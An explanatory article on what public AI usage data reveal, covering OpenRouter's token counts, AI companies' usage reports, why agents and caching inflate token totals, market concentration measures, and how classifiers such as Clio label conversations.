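# What public API usage data reveals about how AI is actually deployed

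## Who publishes usage data and which traffic each source sees

Usage data for AI models show how much people and programs use the models, and for what. Nearly all of these models are large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and write new text in response to what they are sent. ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. Each company that runs or resells models holds only its own usage records, and some companies publish part of them, usually as totals. Economists use the figures to judge which kinds of work AI is reaching, and people who study AI's risks hope to learn from them how often models act with little supervision.

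An *API* (application programming interface) is an interface through which a program, rather than a person at a chat window, sends requests to a model. The text sent to the model is the *prompt*, and the text it returns is the *completion*. Companies measure both in *tokens*, the units a model reads and writes, which are often short words or parts of words. They usually charge by the million tokens. "Token volume" normally means prompt tokens plus completion tokens. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter, uses this definition and counts the reasoning that some models write out before answering as part of the completion.

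### One request from start to finish

In the AI industry, a *marketplace* is a service that passes requests to many companies' models through one API. Researchers rely most on OpenRouter because its usage counts are public. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that 131 companies run the models it offers, up from 78 a year earlier.

Suppose a small firm has written software that summarises customers' complaints. For each complaint, the software sends OpenRouter a prompt (the complaint and an instruction to summarise it), the name of a model, and a key that identifies the firm's account. To try a different model, the firm's programmer changes only the model name.

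OpenRouter then has to find a *provider*, a company with the hardware to run that model. A *closed* model is available only through its developer or the developer's partners, so there may be only one or two candidates. An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training produced) anyone can download and run, so a dozen providers may compete to serve it. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the service by default estimates the effective cost of a good response from each provider, based on recent prices, speed and failure rates. It then picks a provider at random, strongly favouring the best candidates. If that provider returns an error, OpenRouter tries another. It sends follow-up requests in the same conversation to the same provider for as long as that provider stores the earlier text.

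The provider runs the model and returns the completion with a count of the tokens it processed. OpenRouter calculates the price from that count and deducts it from the firm's prepaid credit. According to OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company adds no markup to the provider's price and makes its money from a fee on credit purchases.

OpenRouter mostly keeps metadata about each request, such as the time, the model and the token counts. It does not log the prompt or the response unless the customer opts in to logging, which earns a 1% discount. Some routes also allow OpenRouter or the provider to keep text to catch abuse. The public token counts are largely a by-product of billing, which is a good reason to trust them as counts, but most of the record contains no information about what anyone asked for.

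### The routes to a model

The complaint software used one of several routes to AI. Most people use AI through a consumer app such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft's Copilot, and the company that runs the app also holds the conversations. The larger developers also sell *agents*, products in which the model carries out many steps of a task by itself. Anthropic has two, Claude Code for programming and Cowork for office work. They belong with the apps here because their traffic also stays with the developer.

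Programs can reach a model in more ways. A firm can buy access directly from the developer, through the *first-party API*. It can buy the same model from a cloud company (Amazon, Microsoft and Google all resell models), which suits large businesses that already have a contract and their data there. It can also go through a marketplace. If the model is open-weight, the firm can run it on its own machines, and then nobody outside the firm has a record of the use. Download counts exist for open-weight models, but they don't measure how much the models are used.

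The last route is internal use. AI companies use their own models heavily, sometimes before anyone else can, and none of this use goes through a public sales channel.

OpenRouter's counts cover only traffic through its own marketplace, not through other marketplaces or other routes. When the financial news service Yicai reports the weekly totals, as in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026), it notes that they exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, models on a company's own premises, consumer apps and web products. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, add that the counts exclude large enterprises with negotiated contracts. They describe the remaining buyers as application developers who want to be able to switch.

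The routes can overlap. A request for Claude that goes through OpenRouter may end at Anthropic's own API, so it would appear in OpenRouter's count and, presumably, in the traffic from which Anthropic draws its API sample. Adding the published sources together to get a world total would count some requests twice and miss others.

### Marketplace counts

OpenRouter publishes its usage counts in three forms. The oldest is a web page, *LLM Rankings*, which ranks models by tokens processed over the last day, week and month. Archived copies go back to November 2023.

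OpenRouter also offers the data through an API, which returns the 50 most used public models for each day since 1 January 2025, plus a single row that combines all the rest. Any OpenRouter key gives access, and the licence allows anyone to republish the figures with credit. Token totals by model come from the full record, while totals by subject, such as programming or law, are weekly estimates scaled up from a sample. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a weekly series going back to February 2024 from 437 archived copies of the rankings page, which had complete figures for every model embedded in them.

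The third form is the long study. Aubakirova and colleagues wrote the first in December 2025, as a joint project of OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. They used metadata from billions of requests and had no access to the text. A year later OpenRouter published a successor covering 209 billion requests from December 2025 to November 2026. OpenRouter has an interest in its data appearing to represent the whole market. Aubakirova and colleagues call the platform "a representative lens", a claim that data from one marketplace can't support. OpenRouter is more careful in the 2026 study, where it concedes that it "isn't the whole market". Still, it makes enough of its raw counts public for outsiders to check a good part of its interpretation, which is unusual in this field.

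### Reports from AI companies

A company that runs a chat app has the conversations, so it can report what people asked for as well as how much they used the app. It generally uses software to label the conversations and releases only totals.

The longest-running series of this kind is the Anthropic Economic Index, which began in February 2025 and has published a new report every few months since. Earlier reports each used a seven-day sample. For the latest one, from mid-2026, Anthropic switched to sampling conversations every day, so it can track use by the hour and around particular dates. That report covers Claude's chat app, Cowork, Claude Code and the first-party API, though not every analysis covers all four. It excludes Claude bought through a cloud company, because Anthropic defines its API traffic as what customers route directly through Anthropic. Anthropic has also surveyed users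 since April 2026 and linked about 9,700 respondents to their usage.

Anthropic now releases monthly usage totals, which combine chat and Cowork and list the first-party API separately. It also keeps a public data explorer, last updated on 26 June 2026, with figures for every US state and hundreds of occupations. People outside Anthropic cannot go back to the conversations and label them differently.

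OpenAI's main publication on usage is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 paper that its staff wrote with academic economists. It covers consumer accounts but not the API or business customers. Microsoft has published analyses of Copilot conversations since 2025, including a general usage report that December. Both companies publish charts and totals but not the conversations themselves. Claude has a more regular public record of usage than ChatGPT, although ChatGPT has far more users.

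There is hardly any public information on how AI companies use AI internally. *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, is one exception. In it, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues study how AI has changed work and hiring at the company, and argue that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for other employers. They may be right, but the report covers only one firm, which is describing itself and sells the tools in question.

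### Total token disclosures

Some companies publish a single total for the tokens they processed in a month or a quarter. Google has done so since May 2025, mostly at product events and alongside its financial results, and Microsoft and OpenAI have released similar figures from time to time. The companies follow no fixed schedule and don't release a data file with the total. Google's totals cover all its products, so they include traffic that no sample of conversations captures, but they aren't broken down by product or purpose. They are mainly useful for comparison. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, compared OpenRouter's growth with Google's to see whether the marketplace was growing faster than the rest of the industry, and found that in tokens it was not.

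The table sets the sources against the routes. A dash means that the source gives no figures for that route.

| Source | Developers' own apps | First-party API | Cloud resale | Marketplace | Self-hosted | Inside AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter: rankings, data API, yearly studies | – | – | – | OpenRouter only | – | – |
| Anthropic: Economic Index | Claude | Claude | – | – | – | – |
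| OpenAI: ChatGPT study | ChatGPT, consumer accounts | – | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft: Copilot reports | Copilot | – | – | – | – | – |
| Google: token totals | Google, in one sum | Google, in one sum | Unclear | – | – | Unclear |
| Wilmers and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | Anthropic only |

These sources contain almost no data on cloud resale or self-hosted models. OpenRouter sends some requests to cloud companies, so its counts include a small part of the traffic to the models they host. But if a bank buys Claude from Amazon or runs an open-weight model in its own data centre, its usage doesn't appear in any of these sources. Large and cautious organisations tend to prefer these routes, so public knowledge of how they use AI comes mostly from surveys.

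### How OpenRouter's traffic has grown

OpenRouter's total volume is the longest continuous series available. It was 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues, and 210 trillion in the week that ended on 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global. That is about a 17,500-fold increase in under three years, or a doubling roughly every ten weeks. OpenRouter's newest full-week total, for the last full week of November, is 250 trillion. An earlier Yicai Global report, *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 20th Straight Week* (2026), gives an intermediate figure.

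| Week | Tokens | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 12 billion | Zhang and colleagues |
| Ended 24 November 2025 | 7.18 trillion | Yicai Global |
| From 1 December 2025 | 5.4 trillion | OpenRouter |
| 7 to 13 September 2026 | 127 trillion | Yicai Global |
| October 2026 | 164 trillion | Zhang and colleagues |
| From 9 November 2026 | 182 trillion | OpenRouter |
| Ended 22 November 2026 | 210 trillion | Yicai Global |
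| From 23 November 2026 | 250 trillion | OpenRouter |

These figures come from more than one series. Yicai uses the data OpenRouter releases each week, which runs higher than the figures in OpenRouter's yearly study. For the week of 9 November 2026, Yicai's reported growth rate implies about 194 trillion tokens, while the study has 182 trillion. The gap looks wider a year earlier, although the weeks do not match exactly. This affects growth rates. Yicai's figures give a rise of about 29 times over the year to late November 2026, while OpenRouter reports 39 times for the year to the week of 9 November. The two sources probably count slightly different traffic, so comparisons over time are safer when both figures come from the same source.

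OpenRouter processed 127 trillion tokens in the twelve months to November 2025 and 3,130 trillion in the next twelve months, nearly half of them in the last eight full weeks. Customers sent more requests and the average request became much longer, so the number of people or firms using the service has not grown nearly as much as the token count.

Total traffic on OpenRouter was probably lower in early December 2026 than in late November. The ten most used models handled about 147 trillion tokens in the week to 7 December. Based on the weekly changes listed beside each model, the same ten had handled about 190 trillion the week before. Newly released models offset a small part of that drop.

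## What a token count measures

A token count can rise just because the software people use starts to send longer prompts. OpenRouter processed about 25 times as many tokens in the year to November 2026 as in the year before, but that doesn't show that people gave AI 25 times as much work.

### Five units of use

The published sources count use in five main ways.

| Unit | What it counts | Question it answers |
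|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text that models read and write | How much text do models process? |
| Requests | Separate calls to a model | How often do people and programs call on models? |
| Conversations | Whole exchanges in a chat app | How many separate matters do people bring to AI? |
| Users | Active accounts | How many customers does a service have? |
| Dollars | What customers pay | How much is the use worth to the people who pay for it? |

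Conversations are a natural unit for measuring use of a chat app, but they are harder to count in API traffic, where requests arrive one at a time and often don't show which conversation they belong to. Accounts are an uneven unit because one may belong to a hobbyist and another to a company whose app serves thousands of people.

The best evidence on this unevenness is in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), a finance paper that uses records licensed from OpenRouter. The records cover millions of anonymised accounts from January 2024 to April 2026. On a day when an account was active, it used a median of 79,000 tokens, but the mean was 1.2 million, even after the researchers capped the most extreme values. Over the whole period, the median account was active on three days and used 289,000 tokens, while the mean was 15.9 million tokens. Token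 totals therefore describe the heaviest accounts and contain very little information about the typical one.

Spending comes closest to measuring value, since a customer who pays $10 for a job presumably expects the result to be worth at least that much. But spending excludes free use, and it falls when prices fall, even if the customer's work hasn't changed.

### Why agents inflate token counts

A language model keeps no memory from one request to the next, so the software around it has to send everything the model needs each time. This hardly matters in a short chat, but an agent may call the model dozens of times for a single task.

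Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent's software sends the model instructions and a description of the bug. The model returns a *tool call*, a request for outside software to do something, in this case open a file. The software opens the file and sends the model everything again, with the file's contents added at the end. The model then returns a tool call to run a test, and the software runs it and sends the model the whole history again, with the result added.

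Say the first prompt has *c* tokens, each later prompt is *d* tokens longer than the one before, and the agent makes *n* calls. The first call reads *c* tokens, the second *c* + *d*, the third *c* + 2*d*, and so on. Added together, the calls read

*n·c* + *d·n*(*n* − 1)/2

prompt tokens. With a first prompt of 10,000 tokens, 2,000 more at each step and 20 calls, the starting text accounts for 200,000 tokens (20 × 10,000) and the added text for 380,000 (2,000 × 190). The total is 580,000 tokens. Yet the last prompt, which contains the entire history up to that point, is only 48,000 tokens long. The count is about 12 times the amount of distinct text.

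The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so long tasks use disproportionately many tokens. If the same agent needs 40 calls instead of 20, it reads 1.96 million tokens, 3.4 times as many. Real agents don't follow the formula exactly, because files and test results vary in length and some agents summarise or drop old material to keep the prompt short.

The complaint-summarising firm from the previous section could also use 580,000 prompt tokens by sending 1,000 complaints of 580 tokens each. In a token ranking, its thousand summaries would count the same as one bug fix.

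### How long requests have become

Requests on OpenRouter have grown longer, as one would expect if more of them came from agents and other software that sends a lot of context. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, and the average completion from about 150 to 400. Most of the growth in prompts came from programming, where prompts routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens, while prompts on other subjects stayed fairly short. The study also gives an average of just over 5,400 tokens for prompt and completion together, which is less than the separate figures imply, so all of these numbers are approximate.

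The average has since risen to roughly 15,000 tokens per request, based on OpenRouter's totals for the year to November 2026. If the average in the previous year was around 5,000, the number of requests rose about eightfold and their average length about threefold, which together produce the 25-fold rise in tokens. The number of separate tasks probably rose less than eightfold, because agents spread one task over many requests.

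### Caching lowers the price but not the count

Providers can store their work on the opening part of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt begins with the same text. This is called *caching*, and the repeated tokens are *cached tokens*. According to Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, storing text for the first time costs about as much as an ordinary prompt, while reading it back later is often the cheapest item on the price list.

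In the bug-fixing example, only 48,000 of the 580,000 prompt tokens are new. The other 532,000 repeat text from an earlier call. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, and the provider still has the text stored every time, the programmer pays as much as for 101,200 ordinary tokens. Caching therefore reduces the bill for these tokens to 17% of what it would otherwise be, but the token count is still 580,000.

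Borri and colleagues found that cached tokens rose from near zero in 2024 to between two-fifths and half of all OpenRouter tokens by April 2026. Some of that increase may be an artefact, because OpenRouter began recording cached tokens only partway through the period. The April 2026 share is more reliable, and it means that close to half of the tokens counted by then were text that a provider had already processed in an earlier request.

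### Tokenizers, hidden reasoning and free use

Developers design their own *tokenizers*, the programs that split text into tokens. One model's tokenizer might split a page into 600 tokens and another's into 750, so a customer who switched from the first to the second would appear to use 25% more AI for the same work. The gap can be wider for languages that were rare in the text used to build a tokenizer. OpenRouter bills by the provider's own count, so a ranking by tokens compares models in slightly different units. This matters little when one model has ten times the traffic of another, but it could easily change the order of two models with similar traffic.

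Completion counts also include the reasoning that many models write. Developers often hide this text or show only a summary, although customers still pay for it. Completions have become nearly three times as long, but Aubakirova and colleagues attribute most of that growth to reasoning, so the answers people see have probably grown less. Longer completions have a modest effect on total tokens, because a 400-token completion is only about 6% of a request with a 6,000-token prompt. They affect spending more. Demirer and colleagues found that the median model's price for a completion token was three times its price for a prompt token. At that ratio, the same completion would account for about 17% of the request's cost before caching.

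Free promotions can distort the count much more abruptly. In late August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a cheap programming model called Grok Code Fast 1. xAI subsidised the price and made deals with coding apps, and one popular app, Roo Code, offered the model for free. Within a week it had a huge share of OpenRouter's tokens. Demirer and colleagues found no break in the trends of other leading models around the launch date, and concluded that Grok had added new use instead of taking it from rivals.

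That seems plausible, since people who pay nothing have little reason to limit their use. It also means every other developer's share fell, even if none of them lost customers. Demirer and colleagues attribute a drop in the token share of open-weight models in late 2025 to the popularity of xAI's models. A later giveaway also changed the apparent purpose of xAI's traffic. Programming had often made up more than 80% of it until November, when free access through consumer apps brought in more roleplay and other general use.

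Researchers deal with free use in different ways. Aubakirova and colleagues leave xAI out of their comparison of developers' shares of programming because of its giveaway. Demirer and colleagues drop free requests from some analyses and warn that they may have missed some. Zhang and colleagues exclude free versions from their measurement of how quickly models lose revenue, because free versions earn none. Borri and colleagues describe every record in their data as a paid request.

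### Concentration by tokens and by dollars

The choice of unit can reverse a conclusion. Borri and colleagues used the same records to test, in three different units, whether a few developers are coming to dominate the AI market.

Competition authorities use the *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, or HHI, to measure how concentrated a market is. The index is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares, measured in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a firm with half the market adds 2,500 points and a firm with 5% adds only 25. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

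The table gives the index for developers on OpenRouter at the start and end of the data.

| Measure of use | January 2024 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,765 | 1,565 | −11% |
| Tokens | 1,509 | 1,117 | −26% |
| Dollars | 1,996 | 3,436 | +72% |

By tokens, the marketplace went from the equivalent of 6.6 equal developers to 9. By dollars, it went from 5 to fewer than 3.

*The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, a 2026 paper on concentration in blockchain tokens, reports that American merger guidelines from 2010 treated a market as highly concentrated above 2,500, and that the 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold to 1,800. In April 2026, OpenRouter was well above both thresholds when measured by dollars and well below both when measured by tokens. The thresholds are only a rough guide here, since the customers of one marketplace aren't a market in the legal sense.

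The two results are compatible because prices differ so much between developers. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026), a small tracker that multiplies public token counts by current average prices, estimated in April 2026 that Anthropic had 12.3% of OpenRouter's tokens but 46.3% of the dollars. The index squares each share, so Anthropic adds about 150 points to the token index and about 2,140 to the dollar index. Many cheaper developers also split a growing volume of low-priced tokens, which lowered the token index.

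The token figure is the right one for comparing how much text each developer's models process, but dollars are a better guide to which developers earn enough on the marketplace to pay for their next model. The percentage changes deserve some caution in either case because they start from a single week in January 2024, when OpenRouter handled only 11.4 billion tokens and a few large customers could have shifted the shares.

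Concentration among individual models fell by 69% when measured by tokens, from the equivalent of about 9 models with equal shares to 30. Measured by dollars, it stayed nearly constant at the equivalent of about 10. So spending became concentrated in fewer developers without becoming concentrated in fewer models.

### What the public pages miss

Borri and colleagues present their results partly as a correction to Demirer and colleagues, who had no licensed records. Demirer's team collected its OpenRouter data from the company's public pages and archived copies of them, which showed each model's posted price, its daily tokens and the traffic of the ten largest providers for each model. They could not see what customers paid, which tokens were cached, or what most users did. For some questions they added customer records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Borri's licensed data have one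 row for each account, model and day, with the number of requests, the tokens and the actual cost. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) has since used a larger set of such records, covering about 2,000 trillion tokens, compared with 380 trillion in Borri's data.

The two teams disagree about what happened to the price of a token. Demirer and colleagues averaged the models' posted prices, weighted by each model's tokens, and found that the average stayed roughly constant during 2025, at about $1 per million prompt tokens and $2 to $4 per million completion tokens. Borri and colleagues found that the price customers paid fell by about 30% over the same period, and by about half between January 2024 and April 2026.

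Caching probably explains much of the gap. At a posted price of $1 per million tokens, the bug-fixing agent's prompts would cost 58 cents, or about 10 cents with the caching discount. Someone who sees only the posted price and the token count will calculate $1 per million with or without the discount. The shift towards longer prompts also lowers the average price slightly, because prompt tokens cost less than completion tokens. With completions at $3 per million, the change in request length between 2024 and 2025 would lower the average by about 5%. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their average leaves out caching discounts, and the licensed data supply this missing information.

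Their other disagreement concerns *price elasticity*, the percentage by which use changes when the price rises by 1%. Demirer and colleagues wanted to know whether cheaper AI increases use enough to raise total spending. That requires an elasticity stronger than −1, meaning that a 1% price rise cuts use by more than 1%. Simple comparisons between models are misleading because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. Aubakirova and colleagues made such a comparison and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues instead compared providers that sell the same open-weight model at different prices.

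| What the estimate allows for | Demirer and colleagues | Borri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Changes over time | −0.55 | −0.45 |
| Also lasting differences between models | −1.08 | −1.17 |
| Each model's daily demand and lasting differences between its providers | −1.11 | +0.28 |

The teams' estimates agree closely in every row except the last, which is the most demanding test. The estimate there depends on what happens when one provider changes its price relative to others selling the same model on the same day. Borri's figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but its margin of error, about −0.4 to +1.0, rules out −1.11.

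Caching discounts can't directly account for this difference, because both teams used posted prices in these estimates. Borri's data cover a longer period and include more than the ten largest providers of each model, and either could contribute to the difference. OpenRouter's software also favours cheaper providers by default, so some of the apparent response to price may come from the router rather than from customers, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge.

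The dispute matters less to Demirer and colleagues' main conclusion than it might appear. They inferred from an elasticity near −1 that price cuts were unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. A customer can switch to a cheaper provider without using more AI, so total use should respond to price less than one provider's traffic does. An elasticity closer to zero would strengthen their inference. Neither estimate captures the effect of price cuts over several years, as firms find new uses for cheaper models and rebuild their software around them.

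## How conversations are sorted into categories without people reading them

AI companies mostly sort conversations using *classifiers*. These are programs, often language models themselves, that read each request or conversation and assign it to a category, such as tax questions or love poems.

Some classifiers sort conversations into categories that researchers wrote beforehand. Using a fixed list makes it easy to compare one month with the next, but it misses uses that nobody thought to list. The alternative is to have software group similar conversations and then name the groups, as Anthropic's Clio system does.

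### How Clio groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and gives examples from public data. In one, a user asks for a social media caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio handles a conversation like this in six steps.

1. **Extract attributes.** A small, cheap version of Claude reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Here the answer is a sentence saying that the user wants a caption about digital marketing for small businesses. The instructions tell the model to leave out private details. Ordinary software records simpler attributes, such as the number of turns.
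2. **Group similar conversations.** Another model converts each sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called *k-means* then places *k* centre points among the embeddings, assigns each sentence to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. There can be thousands of groups.
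3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Summarise each group.** A larger model reads a sample of the sentences in a group, along with some from outside it for contrast, and writes a title and a short description. The caption request ends up in a group about social media captions.
5. **Audit for private details.** A model rates each description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes any that could point to an individual or a small organisation.
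6. **Build a hierarchy.** Clio places the groups inside broader ones. Social media captions become part of social media content, which becomes part of digital marketing.

At 2024 prices, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. It can also count the answers to multiple-choice questions, which requires no grouping.

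### Matching conversations to job tasks

For the Economic Index, Anthropic wanted categories that economists already use, so it took them from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which lists nearly 20,000 work tasks. The Index's first study used Clio to find which of these tasks came up in more than four million Claude conversations.

A list that long is awkward to give a model with every conversation, so Anthropic arranged the tasks in a tree. The model picks the broad branch that fits the conversation best, then a narrower branch within it, and finally a single task. Because each task belongs to one or more occupations, Anthropic can also total the results by occupation.

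The match describes what the conversation is about, not who the user is. A student who asks Claude to fix a web page for a class may be counted under a web developer's task. Anthropic now also labels conversations as work, coursework or personal, which helps separate the two. Matching each conversation to a single task is also a simplification. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that about 10% of conversations in the Claude app cover several topics.

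### How OpenAI labels ChatGPT messages

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) relied mainly on fixed lists of categories. It used about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to the HBS AI Institute, a Harvard group. Software first removed personal details such as names. Language models then labelled individual messages by topic (24 options), by whether they seemed to be for work, and by whether the user was asking for information, asking for a piece of work, or just expressing something. The models also saw up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation for context.

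The work classifier is a model that replies with a 1 if the last message seems likely to be part of someone's job and a 0 if it doesn't. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which applies similar labels to public conversations, reproduces the classifier's instructions. They give a request to rewrite an HR complaint as an example of work and a question about whether ice reduces pimples as an example of non-work. The model isn't given the user's occupation, so a nurse's question about a patient's pimples would probably get a 0.

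OpenAI's researchers used O*NET too, but they matched messages to 332 broad work activities instead of thousands of specific tasks. They also counted all messages, whereas the Index's task figures cover only conversations that match a job task. The two methods would produce different shares even if the users were identical.

Labelling messages instead of conversations can also change each category's share. Suppose 50 people ask for recipes in two messages each, and 50 others ask for help with code in eight messages each. Code accounts for half of the conversations but 80% of the messages. For some Clio analyses, Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations. For others they sampled Claude's responses, which made long conversations more likely to be included.

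To study how use differs between occupations, OpenAI's researchers had to link ChatGPT accounts to employment data. They did this in a *data clean room*, a secure environment where an outside company holds the linked records. They could run only queries approved in advance. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that these queries returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

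### How OpenRouter labels prompts

OpenRouter's method is the crudest of the three. It takes a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses from customers who agreed to share them in exchange for a discount. Aubakirova and colleagues report that OpenRouter passes up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt to Google's commercial text classifier, designed for general text such as web pages and news articles. The classifier returns one or more subject labels, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the researchers ignore labels that score below 0.5.

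The researchers then translated Google's subjects into their own categories. Google's programming and computer science labels became "programming". "Roleplay" combines Google's labels for roleplaying games, adult content and some creative dialogue, so an adult story with no roleplay in it could still count as roleplay. Prompts that fit nowhere went into "others", which the study leaves out of most of its charts, so its percentages mostly describe the prompts the classifier could place. The labels are consistent only from May 2025.

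The 1,000-character limit is a serious problem for classifying agents' prompts. In English, 1,000 characters is roughly 250 tokens. That is about 4% of a 6,000-token prompt, the average in late 2025, and just over 1% of a 20,000-token programming prompt. An agent's prompt usually opens with the software developer's standing instructions, which describe the agent's role and its tools, and the user's request comes later.

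A classifier can mislabel a conversation when the app puts its own instructions before the user's request. If a lawyer uses a coding agent to compare two contracts, the prompt opens with several pages on how to edit code and run tests, so the classifier would probably label it as programming. Character apps, where people chat with a fictional persona, have the same problem. Their prompts begin with a description of the character, so if a teenager asks the character for help with French homework, the label is likely to be roleplay.

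A larger sample wouldn't fix this, because every request from the same app starts with the same text and gets the same wrong label. An agent also resends its instructions at every step, so one misread task can add hundreds of thousands of tokens to the wrong category. Removing standing instructions before classifying a prompt would make the problem much smaller, but Aubakirova and colleagues don't specify whether OpenRouter does this.

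If the classifier doesn't distinguish the user's task from the software that sent the request, its categories show which kinds of software send requests. This may make little difference for programming, since most people who use a coding agent are writing code. Smaller categories could be distorted more. If a few percent of the work in coding agents is really legal or financial, it could easily exceed all the traffic that the classifier labels as law or finance.

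### How often people agree with the labels

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio in two ways. People reviewed samples of its output, and the researchers ran it on conversations they had asked Claude to write, for which they knew the right category.

| What they tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Summaries of 100 random conversations | 93% accurate |
| Summaries of 100 conversations flagged as possibly harmful | 98% accurate |
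| 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups | About 3% did not clearly belong |
| 19,476 invented conversations on ordinary topics | 94% in the right category |
| 19,488 invented conversations on harmful topics | 84% in the right category |

These are good results for broad topics. The invented conversations were probably easier to sort than real ones, because Claude wrote each one about a single assigned subject. Among the real conversations, most faulty summaries came from long ones that covered several topics.

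Anthropic warns that the 2024 tests covered only conversation topics and should not be cited as evidence for labels of Claude's behaviour or the user's emotional state. Labels for how a user and a model divide up the work also need their own tests, because they involve more judgement than topic labels do.

OpenAI's researchers couldn't read the messages in their sample, so they tested their classifiers on *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of conversations. Its creators offered free access to two chatbots running on OpenAI's models and asked users for permission to publish their conversations. The test used 149 conversations, and the human labellers often disagreed with one another, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the study's methods.

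Researchers measure this kind of agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how much people agree when they label the same conversations, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. Pairs of people scored 0.46 on topic, which means they agreed on about 57% of conversations if chance alone would produce 20% agreement. They scored 0.13, barely better than chance, on whether the user seemed satisfied with the answer. When people label a question this inconsistently, there is no reliable answer to check a classifier against. The topic shares are more trustworthy, but a difference of a few percentage points between similar topics could result from how the instructions define them.

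WildChat also represents ordinary use imperfectly. Tamkin and colleagues found that a large share of its conversations were requests to write prompts for an image generator. A classifier that works well on WildChat may do worse on the conversations a company wants to study.

A separate study, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), applied OpenAI's topic labels to conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It notes that OpenAI's "practical guidance" category doesn't distinguish questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice. Even a classifier that agreed perfectly with human labelers could not separate the two using that category. The study also notes that it used OpenAI's models to label conversations with OpenAI's product, as OpenAI does. Aubakirova and colleagues describe how OpenRouter's labels were produced but give no accuracy figure.

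### Why rare categories look too common

Even a classifier that is right 99% of the time can be badly wrong about a rare use. Two error rates matter here. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the classifier catches. The *false-positive rate* is the share of all other cases that it wrongly includes. Together they determine the share that a report will show:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

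Suppose 0.1% of conversations involve a rare activity, and the classifier correctly flags 90% of those conversations but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 true cases and 9,990 of the other 999,000 conversations. The report would show 10,890 cases, or 1.09%, more than ten times the true share.

The same classifier does far better with common categories.

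| True share | Observed share | Flagged cases that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27.7% | 97% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 1% |

Classification errors also obscure trends. If the rare activity doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of conversations, the observed share would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%, and most readers would conclude that nothing had changed.

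In principle, researchers can work backwards from the observed share:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

To estimate a category's true share from the observed share, researchers need to know the classifier's false-positive rate very precisely. If the observed share is 1.09% and the real false-positive rate is 1%, researchers who assume a rate of 0.9% will estimate a true share of 0.21%, twice the correct figure. If they assume 1.1%, their estimate will be negative. A test on 149 conversations can't provide that precision, because even if it found no false positives, the real rate could still be as high as 2%.

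Clio's open-ended groups are also biased towards alarming results. Anthropic reports that the instructions for naming groups slightly favour titles that clearly describe harm, and that Claude tends to find a problem when asked to look for one. Ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic recommends giving the model an explicit "nothing notable" option. Two runs on the same data will also produce different groups. Anthropic advises against using the size of these groups to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends a classifier with fixed categories for such measurements, though the formula above would still apply to it.

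### What privacy rules hide

Minimum group sizes protect people with unusual problems but also hide unusual uses. If Clio takes a sample of 250,000 conversations and drops groups with fewer than 50, a use has to make up at least 0.02% of the sample to appear under its own name. Anthropic sometimes merges groups that are too small to publish, so a published group may contain unrelated activities. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum sizes and can trace results to accounts, so it can see rare uses that the public reports leave out.

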